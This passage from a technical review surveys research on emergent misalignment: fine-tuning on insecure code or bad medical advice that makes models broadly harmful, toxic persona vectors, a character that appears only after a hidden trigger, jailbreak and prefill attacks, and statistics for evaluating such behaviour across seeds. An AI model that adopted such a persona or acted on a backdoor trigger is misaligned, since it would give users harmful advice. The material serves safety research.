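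Something similar may have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that was harmful. When only 5% were harmful, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% harmful data for health advice and 75% for code. They graded responses from 1 to 5 and counted only 4 and 5 as misaligned, so responses could have become worse without affecting the score. The true rate could also have been above zero but too low to detect.

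After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, a model that had learned insecure code had a misalignment score of only 0.5%, but its toxic persona feature was still more active than it had been originally. Such recoveries may not be as fast as they appear. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment that seemed almost immediate was largely due to a difference in response length between the datasets.

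A cue in the prompt can control whether a model's activations move along the persona direction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength of a trained "evil" character rose and fell with the projection of the model's activations onto that character's persona vector. In a model trained to show the character only after a trigger, jailbreak prompts activated the vector only when the trigger was present.

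### Why training may favor the general solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, giving harmful answers only to medical questions, or a general one, being harmful on any topic. Both fit the training data, but Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution has a lower loss and holds up better when they perturb the weights.

The narrow solution was hard to obtain, according to the research update. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that was misaligned on about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medical questions. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with smaller shares of bad data it learned neither medical nor general misalignment well.

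The researchers succeeded in limiting the misalignment to medical advice by penalizing the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on non-medical text. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, it became broadly misaligned again.

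The researchers then rescaled each trained update to different sizes and measured the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller update. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added noise.

Surprisingly, a general rule predicts medical answers better than a rule made for medicine. One of the researchers suggests that the narrow rule needs an internal test for medical questions, and that the training loss is high when this test fails. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the narrow model gives the harmful token a probability of 90% when it recognizes the subject, but 0.1% in the 2% of cases where it doesn't, its average loss is 0.24. A general model that always gives the token 80% has a loss of 0.22, even though it does worse on 98% of the examples.

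A reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming evil on unrelated topics such as dinner parties. The researchers had not measured failures to recognize medical questions. Another reader proposed that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule linking particular inputs to particular outputs.

A general solution is also easier to learn if the model already contains most of it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues showed that moving along such a direction helps with the training task by steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, which lowered its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones.

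Transfer could look all-or-nothing if training favors one of two solutions. If one training method leads to the general solution and another to the narrow one, the first model will be misaligned on many subjects and the second only on the trained subject. But the general model was misaligned on only 40% of general questions, so its behavior was graded.

Some models fall between the two solutions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the trained update, when broad misalignment appeared. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly to affect the measured rate. Scaling up the update did not produce broad misalignment in a model trained with a strong penalty. Two models can therefore both have a measured rate of 0% but differ internally, and scaling up their updates can reveal the difference.

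### LoRA rank

If a model becomes broadly misaligned because that is an easy way to fit the data, the amount of misalignment should depend on the size of the update. A small update may only be able to strengthen an existing persona, while a larger one can learn the specific task. Cundy (2025) tested this at the research organization FAR.AI in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* He expected updates of intermediate rank to produce the most misalignment, because the smallest updates would learn too little of anything.

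Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as rank increased, but misalignment rose to a peak near rank 50 and then declined. Cundy acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of responses were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, where he expected it to disappear.

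Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same kind of insecure code, with one seed at each rank, and found no intermediate peak. They also measured the cosine between the change in the model's activations and a misalignment direction.

| Training method | Misaligned responses | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
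| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

Misalignment and movement along the direction declined together. On a different set of texts, all the cosines were negative, but their order was the same.

The learning rate might explain part of the disagreement. When Drake and Eberstadt cut it by about two thirds, the rank-1 model learned nothing and showed no extra misalignment. At that rate, misalignment could peak at a higher rank. They therefore interpret their results as a combined effect of rank and the amount of training. The two studies also used different versions of the model, and Cundy notes that models with lower loss more often answered in code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent. When Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent prose to check for this problem, misalignment still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at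 rank 64.

The decline with rank doesn't occur for every dataset or model size. In smaller Qwen models trained on insecure code, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank. With bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 25.1% of the time after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that insecure code is far from broad misalignment in the model's representations, so a model with enough capacity can learn the coding task separately, while a small update relies on the persona. Bad medical advice is close enough that learning it causes broad misalignment with either method. They could not measure this distance well directly, so they measured how much steering along the persona direction changed each fully fine-tuned model's training loss. The slopes were 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150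 for medical advice, in the same order as the misalignment rates of 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. With only four datasets and one seed for each, the match is suggestive at most.

### Removing the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a misalignment direction from a model's activations during training can increase misalignment, though it should prevent it if movement along that direction is the cause. When they did this throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three seeds, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random vectors of the same size did not increase it.

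The optimizer may have compensated for the steering applied during training. If fitting the data requires a position of 3 along the direction and steering subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5, and the model is at 5 once the steering stops. The same reasoning explains how Chen and colleagues prevent unwanted traits by adding the vector during training. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1.

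Ablation leaves the optimizer nothing to compensate for, because it removes any movement along the direction before later layers can use it. Nadaf ablated the persona directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%. Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment by ablating the persona direction while training on insecure code. They attribute the different outcomes for code and medical advice to the data, but the difference between subtraction and ablation may matter as much.

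A major drawback of Nadaf's intervention was that the model did not learn the narrow solution either. Its rate of bad advice on the trained subject fell from 90% to zero. Ablation may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless adviser on any subject. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) constrained a small set of features during training instead of removing whole directions, and reports reductions in emergent misalignment of up to 95% across six training domains.

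The timing of an intervention also matters. When Nadaf ablated the same directions only while an already fine-tuned model was generating text, misalignment fell by just 36%. The directions seem necessary for the behavior to develop, but once it has developed, the model may produce much of it without them. The smaller drop could also mean that ablation is less effective at that stage.

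## Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a different seed can teach it a different rule, even when the usual test shows no difference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the kind used in training. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*,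 found that these models form two clusters, one that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words and another that uses shortcuts that depend on syntax. Blending the weights of two models from the same cluster gave another good model, but blending across clusters raised the loss. The division was not perfectly sharp, since models near the edge of one cluster behaved a little like those in the other.

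### Runs that split into two groups

A hundred runs are enough to show that results vary widely across seeds, but researchers need many runs under many conditions to see how that variation changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds for each model size and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group, and more runs fell into the high-accuracy group as model size increased.

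They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released language model. Training it from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and did 80 runs for each share. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near 0% on the MMLU test. At 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

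MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a score near 0% means that the model did not give a valid option. The two groups at 10% differ mainly in whether the run learned the answer format. Only some runs in the upper group also recovered some of the model's knowledge. Using the format, like boxing an answer, is a single behavior that applies to every question, which may be why the runs fall into two distinct groups.

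In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. Moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one gave the same result in the training examples but different results in the test sentences. For example, given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while a model that moves the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

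In one set of 80 runs with six-layer models, most runs scored 100% on the test sentences and some scored 0%, so nearly every run consistently applied one of two rules. Three-layer models trained on the same task and data clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Model size can therefore affect whether runs fall into two groups or differ by degrees.

### How steadily improving odds can produce a jump

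Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and larger models succeed more often. If p is the chance of success, the average score over many runs is 0.9p, which rises as smoothly as p does. But the median score jumps from 0% to 90% when p passes one half.

| Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
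| 90% | 81% | 90% |

Zhao and colleagues found that the most common accuracy across runs in the addition experiment jumped at a certain model size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. However, highly successful runs appeared abruptly between two and three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs still failed at that size, and success became the usual outcome only in larger models.

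Developers usually train one model of each size, so they can mistake a gradual rise in the success rate across seeds for a sudden jump. If the success rates at five increasing sizes are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, a developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. This looks like a fixed threshold, but a second developer using other seeds could find it at a different size. There is also a 41% chance that at least one larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, which makes the ability seem to appear and disappear as size increases.

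A run's odds of success do not always improve with model size. In a similar experiment on counting, average accuracy first fell as models got wider, then recovered at greater widths. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the accuracy of the successful runs kept rising with width. A developer with only one run per size could easily have mistaken the drop for a loss of skill.

### Are the jumps an artifact of the metric?

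Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it, particularly if it appears suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A score that requires every token to be right stays low at first and then rises steeply, as in the earlier example of a ten-token phrase. If errors are independent and per-digit accuracy rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on a five-digit answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

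"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. Accuracy seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models, but when the same outputs were rescored by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly with size. A larger test set showed that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labeled emergent appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option is the most probable.

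Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, over the course of pretraining. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

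Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two groups of runs would merge under a continuous metric. For addition, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer and averaged it over the test problems, because averaging over all tokens would have hidden the few badly predicted digits among the many easy ones. The runs still formed two groups. The MMLU runs with 10% MMLU data also formed two groups when scored by loss, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). Loss also separated the 5% runs into groups, where accuracy near 0% had hidden the differences. The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

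A continuous metric can still make runs look grouped when they are not, because it can compress part of a range. Suppose the logit gap between the right answer and its competitor is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across runs. The probability of the right answer would be below 10% or above 90% in 78% of runs, even though the gaps are not grouped. The loss compresses only the successful runs. It would put about half of the runs close to zero and spread the rest evenly up to about 10, without a second peak. Two separate peaks in the loss, as in the MMLU runs, are therefore better evidence of real groups than two peaks in probability. This evidence is weaker for the counting runs, because Zhao and colleagues found that the losses of the failed runs were more spread out.

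Reviews of this debate now take a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the split of seeds into two groups as one of the discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers do not yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. Both explanations can apply to the same graph, since exact-match scoring can exaggerate the difference between two model sizes while the runs at each size fall into separate groups.

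### Does ordinary fine-tuning split runs in the same way?

In their Qwen experiment, Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining a partly erased model, so every run had to rebuild a layer and relearn how to turn the model's internal states into words. A LoRA run starts with the original model intact. The experiment shows that training runs from a pretrained model can fall into two groups, but not how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

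In an example closer to ordinary practice, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026, *Below the Noise Floor*) used LoRA to train a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the right software function for a healthcare request from two to four candidates. In one version, the model learned from both the correct answers and the probabilities that a larger model gave each candidate, a method called knowledge distillation. Five seeds gave accuracies of 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. With the correct answers alone, six seeds averaged 82.6%, and accuracy did not collapse in any of the runs.

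Sumit and colleagues describe the distillation results as bimodal, but five runs are too few to distinguish two groups from a wide spread, and the run at 62.2% lies between the supposed groups. The contrast was sharper in a different version of distillation, where one of three runs scored 0.9% and the other two averaged about 85%. In the failed run, the model wrote out its reasoning and then usually stopped before naming a function. As with MMLU, failing to finish in the required format brought the score almost to zero, regardless of what the model had learned about the task.

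These tests used new phrasings of the trained requests, so they measure how well the model learned the task more than how far a behavior transferred. The Hitler models of Dubiński and colleagues are a closer example of varying transfer, because they responded very differently to the same altered prompt.

### Pretraining seeds and a long tail of good runs

Developers who fine-tune a released model can change the fine-tuning seed but not the pretraining seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied how much the pretraining seed matters by pretraining 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and data order.

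The models learned about an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The text identified each city by a number and never gave its coordinates, but it contained many facts such as the distance between two cities. To predict this text well, a model had to work out where the cities were. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct.

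The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park treat accuracy up to 20.5% as no transfer. Guessing gives 6%, always choosing the most common angle gives 10%, and models that had seen no statements connecting the two groups of cities reached at most 20%.

| Accuracy on mixed questions | Number of runs | Share of runs |
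|---|---|---|
| 20.5% or less | 216 | 78% |
| 20.5–30% | 47 | 17% |
| 30–40% | 12 | 4% |
| 40% or more | 3 | 1% |

The runs in the addition experiment fell into two groups, but these runs are spread over a continuous range. Most are at the floor, fewer reach higher accuracies, and the best run gets only half of the mixed questions right. The labels "transfer" and "no transfer" come from a cutoff placed within that range, although many runs lie well below it.

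The usual measurements, in-domain accuracy and pretraining loss, would not have identified the runs that did well on mixed questions. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89% of in-domain questions correctly, and models that failed on mixed questions did about as well in-domain as models that succeeded. Lower pretraining loss was correlated with better transfer overall (r = −0.41), but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 that scored above 30% on mixed questions, about as many as 27 randomly chosen runs would.

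To compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The pretraining run accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. This share was inflated because they had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range, so they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen models, fine-tuning each ten times, and the share fell to 73.6%.

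The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the cutoff. The best of the seven models scored between 34% and 45% across its 14 runs, and the two worst never exceeded 10%. One model in the middle ranged from 9% to 31%, so a single run could have made it look like either a clear failure or one of the better models.

That division of the variance may not apply to other tasks. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 classifiers from the same pretrained BERT, and the classifiers' accuracy on swapped sentences still varied by 66 points. Their runs differed in both the random initialization of the classification layer and the order of the data, whereas Yang and Park changed only the order.

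Yang and Park could not trace good transfer to particular starting weights or a particular data order. They took ten seeds and pretrained a model with every combination of one seed's starting weights and another's data order. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. The two best new combinations each outperformed both of the seeds they came from. Yang and Park pretrained each combination only once, but the results suggest that a developer cannot count on starting weights that worked well once to work well with new data.

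### Copying a representation into another model

Yang and Park call pretraining a lottery over representations. They argue that each run forms its own internal map of the cities, and that the quality of this map largely determines what fine-tuning can achieve. To test this, they first added a signal based on each city's true coordinates to the model's internal states throughout training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, so an accurate map is enough for good transfer in this world. Merely marking each city with a distinctive signal is not enough, since accuracy stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent but wrong position.

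They then tried to copy the map that one of the best runs had learned on its own into two of the worst. They continued pretraining the weak models on ordinary text with an added penalty,

‖h(x) − h_T(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the weak model's hidden state after the fifth of its six layers and h_T(x) is the strong model's state for the same text. They kept the penalty during fine-tuning as well. For comparison, they trained the weak models to match the strong model's next-token probabilities, which copies its behavior instead of its internal states.

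| What the weak model copied | Weak model A | Weak model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Next-token probabilities | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Internal states | 28.0% | 27.1% |

*Accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning.*

Copying the behavior could be seen as a weak treatment, because it raised how often the models chose the same most probable token only from 81% to 83–84%. But it also cut the remaining difference between their probabilities by more than half, and weighting the behavior penalty five times as heavily raised accuracy only to about 11%. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text almost identically and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

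The improvement was graded. Yang and Park had the same weak recipient copy each of 274 runs in turn. The recipient's accuracy tended to be higher when the run it copied transferred better under fine-tuning that could change its internal states only slowly (r = 0.70). The 28% reached by copying was still well short of the 90% that the true coordinates made possible. They could not identify which property of a map makes it useful, and simple measures of its geometry barely predicted transfer.

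Accuracy on the training task may be a poor guide to accuracy on mixed questions because, in ordinary fine-tuning, a model with a poor map can still fit the training questions by reshaping the map. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the internal states, many of these models could no longer learn the task, and in-domain accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. It also predicted accuracy on mixed questions better, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.51.

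A repeat of the copying experiment used Pythia, a series of language models released with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. The new task involved fictional people, cities and countries. The training text gave the city each person lives in and the country each city is in. It also gave the country of residence for 240 of the 400 people, and the test was to name the country for the other 160.

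After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten runs of the 160-million-parameter model and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter model. The variation was graded, and every run scored well above the 5% expected from guessing. The pretraining seed made a smaller relative difference here than in the world of cities.

Copying internal states from a strong run raised the weakest 160-million-parameter model from 22% to 40%. Holding the internal states steady could account for part of such a gain, so Yang and Park also tied the weak model to its own original states, and it reached 26%. In the larger model, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised two weak runs from 28% and 37% to between 47% and 56%.

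Copying from early layers added little or nothing beyond the control. In the larger model, Yang and Park first tried middle layers with stronger penalties, which also failed, and then moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties. They report each run's best score during fine-tuning, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The comparison with the control is more reliable because both were scored the same way. At the two deep layers, copying beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of settings and models, with no overlap between individual runs.

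### Checkpoints from a single pretraining run

The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on which checkpoint of a pretraining run it starts from. In the insecure-code experiment from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), fine-tuning increased misalignment at some checkpoints and decreased it at others. The researchers measured misalignment by the probability the model gave to misaligned answer options, for example when a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do. A small shift in that probability can reverse the direction of the effect, so the reversals don't imply that some checkpoints became broadly malicious and neighboring ones especially safe.

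Prompting experiments on the same models show much larger swings. In one, the prompt contained subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. When it failed, it continued the sequence instead of doing the arithmetic. These reversals would have been easy to miss if OLMo3's developers had not released hundreds of intermediate checkpoints.

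The swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones, so scoring each answer as simply right or wrong cannot explain them. One more training step hardly changed the models' answers, even with a high learning rate, so the models were not at a point where a small update would flip their behavior. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

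The researchers propose that simple pattern-matching circuits and more general ones compete for limited space in the model, and that recent pretraining data determine which kind wins. In a small test on the sequence problems, they continued pretraining on data selected to favor one or the other, and the model settled into the intended behavior. For insecure code, they only conjecture that the representation linking such code to a bad persona breaks down and recovers during pretraining. Persona vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but the conjecture could still be true because the persona could persist while its connection to insecure code changes.

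Yang and Park's small models were more stable. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of these models from earlier checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, the results correlated strongly with those from the final checkpoints (r = 0.84). For the slowest runs, the earlier checkpoint was at or near the end of pretraining, which raises the correlation somewhat. OLMo's training text is far more varied than the small models' statements about cities, so OLMo may have more competition between ways of answering.

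A test that takes little compute can help a developer choose which checkpoint to fine-tune. The OLMo researchers used their prompting tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same further training. After training on math, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that prefill the start of a harmful answer, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final pretraining checkpoint, which developers would normally use.

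## How to summarize an evaluation when transfer may be all-or-nothing

If every prompt elicits a behavior about equally often, the mean rate and its uncertainty describe the model well. If only some prompts are affected, a developer needs both the share of affected prompts and the rate on those prompts, because the mean is only their product. For example, a mean of 24% could come from 30% of the prompts eliciting the behavior 80% of the time.

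| Pattern in the results | Main figure to report | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate rates that vary smoothly | Mean rate with a 95% interval | Spread of the rates of single prompts |
| Prompts near 0% or near the maximum | Share of prompts that show the behavior | Rate on those prompts |
| Behavior that depends on a cue | Separate rates with and without the cue | The wordings tested |
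| Training runs in two groups | Share of runs that show the behavior, and the number of runs | Average within each group |
| One domain's rate predicts another's | Intercept and slope of the fitted line | Error when predicting a model left out of the fit |

Reporting the share of results that show a behavior requires a cutoff for what counts as showing it. If the results form two groups, few lie in between, so moving the cutoff hardly changes the share. But in Yang and Park's pretraining runs, raising the cutoff from 20.5% to 30% accuracy would reduce the share of successful runs from 22% to 5%, so a histogram describes those runs better.

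A fitted line, such as the probit line for unsafe advice, applies only to the domains used to fit it. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. They then removed the part of each result that in-domain accuracy predicted. The remaining variation was positively correlated between some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated between others, and the sign for a given pair could change with the model. One out-of-domain test is therefore a poor substitute for several.

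### How many responses to sample per prompt

The beta-binomial model describes how much prompts differ. It assumes that each prompt has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that responses to the same prompt are independent given that rate. The mean rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two responses to the same prompt is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If a developer samples K responses per prompt and calculates a rate for each prompt, the variance of those observed rates is

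μ(1 − μ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

When K is 1, this equals μ(1 − μ) for every ρ, so one response per prompt gives no information about ρ. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a 50% rate and adds an intermediate case.

| True rates of the prompts | ρ | Variance, one response each | Variance, ten responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
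| All at 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Even two or three responses give a rough estimate of ρ. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts and passed all five on 47.5% of the problems. If its chance of passing had been 59.6% on every problem, it would have passed all five on only about 7.5% of them. The beta distribution fitted to GPT-4.1's results had α = 0.17 and β = 0.11. Both are below 1, so the distribution is U-shaped, with most pass rates near 0% or 100%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which tends to push rates toward the extremes, so the correlation may be lower at higher temperatures.

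Estimating the rate for a single prompt takes more responses. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* gives a rule of thumb that, with n samples, rates below 1/n will probably look like zero. For example, a prompt with a 5% rate has a 60% chance of never showing the behavior in ten responses. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 responses.

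A prompt that shows the behavior in all ten sampled responses may still have a true rate well below 100%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a way to include this uncertainty in a count of affected prompts. The method assigns a beta distribution to each prompt's rate and updates that distribution with the observed responses. If all rates are equally plausible at first, a prompt that shows the behavior in ten of ten responses has a 69% chance of a true rate above 90%, and a prompt that shows it in nine of ten has a 30% chance. Adding these chances over all the prompts gives the expected number of prompts with a true rate above 90%.

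A developer can also use a fitted distribution to predict results over more responses than they sampled. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of beta distributions to five attempts per question and estimated two measures of success over 60 attempts. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they treated each observed rate as the true one. The improvement was smaller on sets of about 30 to 50 math problems. Direct counting was more accurate once they had as many attempts as the measure required.

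Their selection procedure chose a single beta distribution for every set of science questions. The questions in a set could still form two groups, because a single beta distribution can be U-shaped. The way to tell is to look at the shape of the fitted distribution rather than count its components.

### How many training runs to test

Sampling more responses from one model doesn't show what another seed would produce. If 30% of runs show a behavior, the chance that none of five runs shows it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A developer needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once or more, because nine is the smallest n for which 0.7ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

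| Share of runs that show the behavior | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five clean runs are weak evidence that a training recipe is safe, because the 95% upper limit on the share of affected runs is still 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. After two clean runs, the limit is 78%.

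Seeing a behavior in one run is also much easier than estimating the share of runs that show it. If the true share is 30%, nine runs give a standard error of 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 84 runs. Few developers can afford that many, but they can report how many runs they trained and how many showed the behavior, because "one of five runs" is much more informative than an average rate of 18%.

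### Tests for two groups

Hartigan's dip test is the most common test for whether results have more than one peak. It uses the data's cumulative curve, which gives the share of results at or below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. *Sparse clusterability* defines the dip as the largest vertical distance between the data's curve and the closest single-peaked curve. If half the runs score 0 and half score 1, the dip is 0.25, the maximum. To get a p-value, researchers compare the dip with the dips of random samples from a single-peaked distribution, usually a uniform one.

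Zhao and colleagues used the dip test to confirm that the losses of their 80 partly erased Qwen2.5 models fell into two groups. But the test can miss groups that overlap. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that in simulations with 31,000 points from two equally large normal distributions, the test usually became significant only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A mixture of two such distributions has only one peak unless their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

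Mixture models are used to find groups rather than peaks. A researcher fits one normal distribution to the data, then two, and checks whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. The result includes the size, center and spread of each group, which the summary needs. However, two normal distributions can also fit a single long-tailed group better than one can. *The Bimodality Index*, which applies mixture models to gene activity in tumors, treats a separation of 4 standard deviations as a strong pattern, 3 as weak and 2 as very weak. Even its smallest simulated datasets had 50 measurements.

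A simpler measure is the bimodality coefficient, which in large samples is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis. Researchers usually take values above 0.555 to indicate two groups, but a single group with a long tail can also exceed this threshold. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using the coefficient with the dip test and looking at the distribution when their results conflict.

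These tests have little statistical power with five runs. Even if scores were uniformly distributed from 0 to 100%, five runs would leave the middle third empty, with at least one run on each side, 12% of the time. With 20 runs, the chance is about 0.03%. With only a few runs, listing every score is more informative than reporting a p-value.

The data must also be able to take intermediate values. If a developer samples one response per prompt, or uses greedy decoding, every result is 0 or 1, and a dip test will find two groups even if every prompt has the same 50% rate.

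### Standard errors for related prompts

Evaluations often contain several versions of the same question, or several questions about one passage. If a model tends to respond similarly to all of them, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. If each group has m prompts and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts.

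Suppose a test has 20 topics with five paraphrases each, and the behavior appears on half the prompts. If the 100 results were independent, the standard error would be 5 percentage points. If transfer is all-or-nothing by topic, the correlation between results within a topic (ρ) is 1 and the test has only 20 independent results, so the standard error is 11 points.

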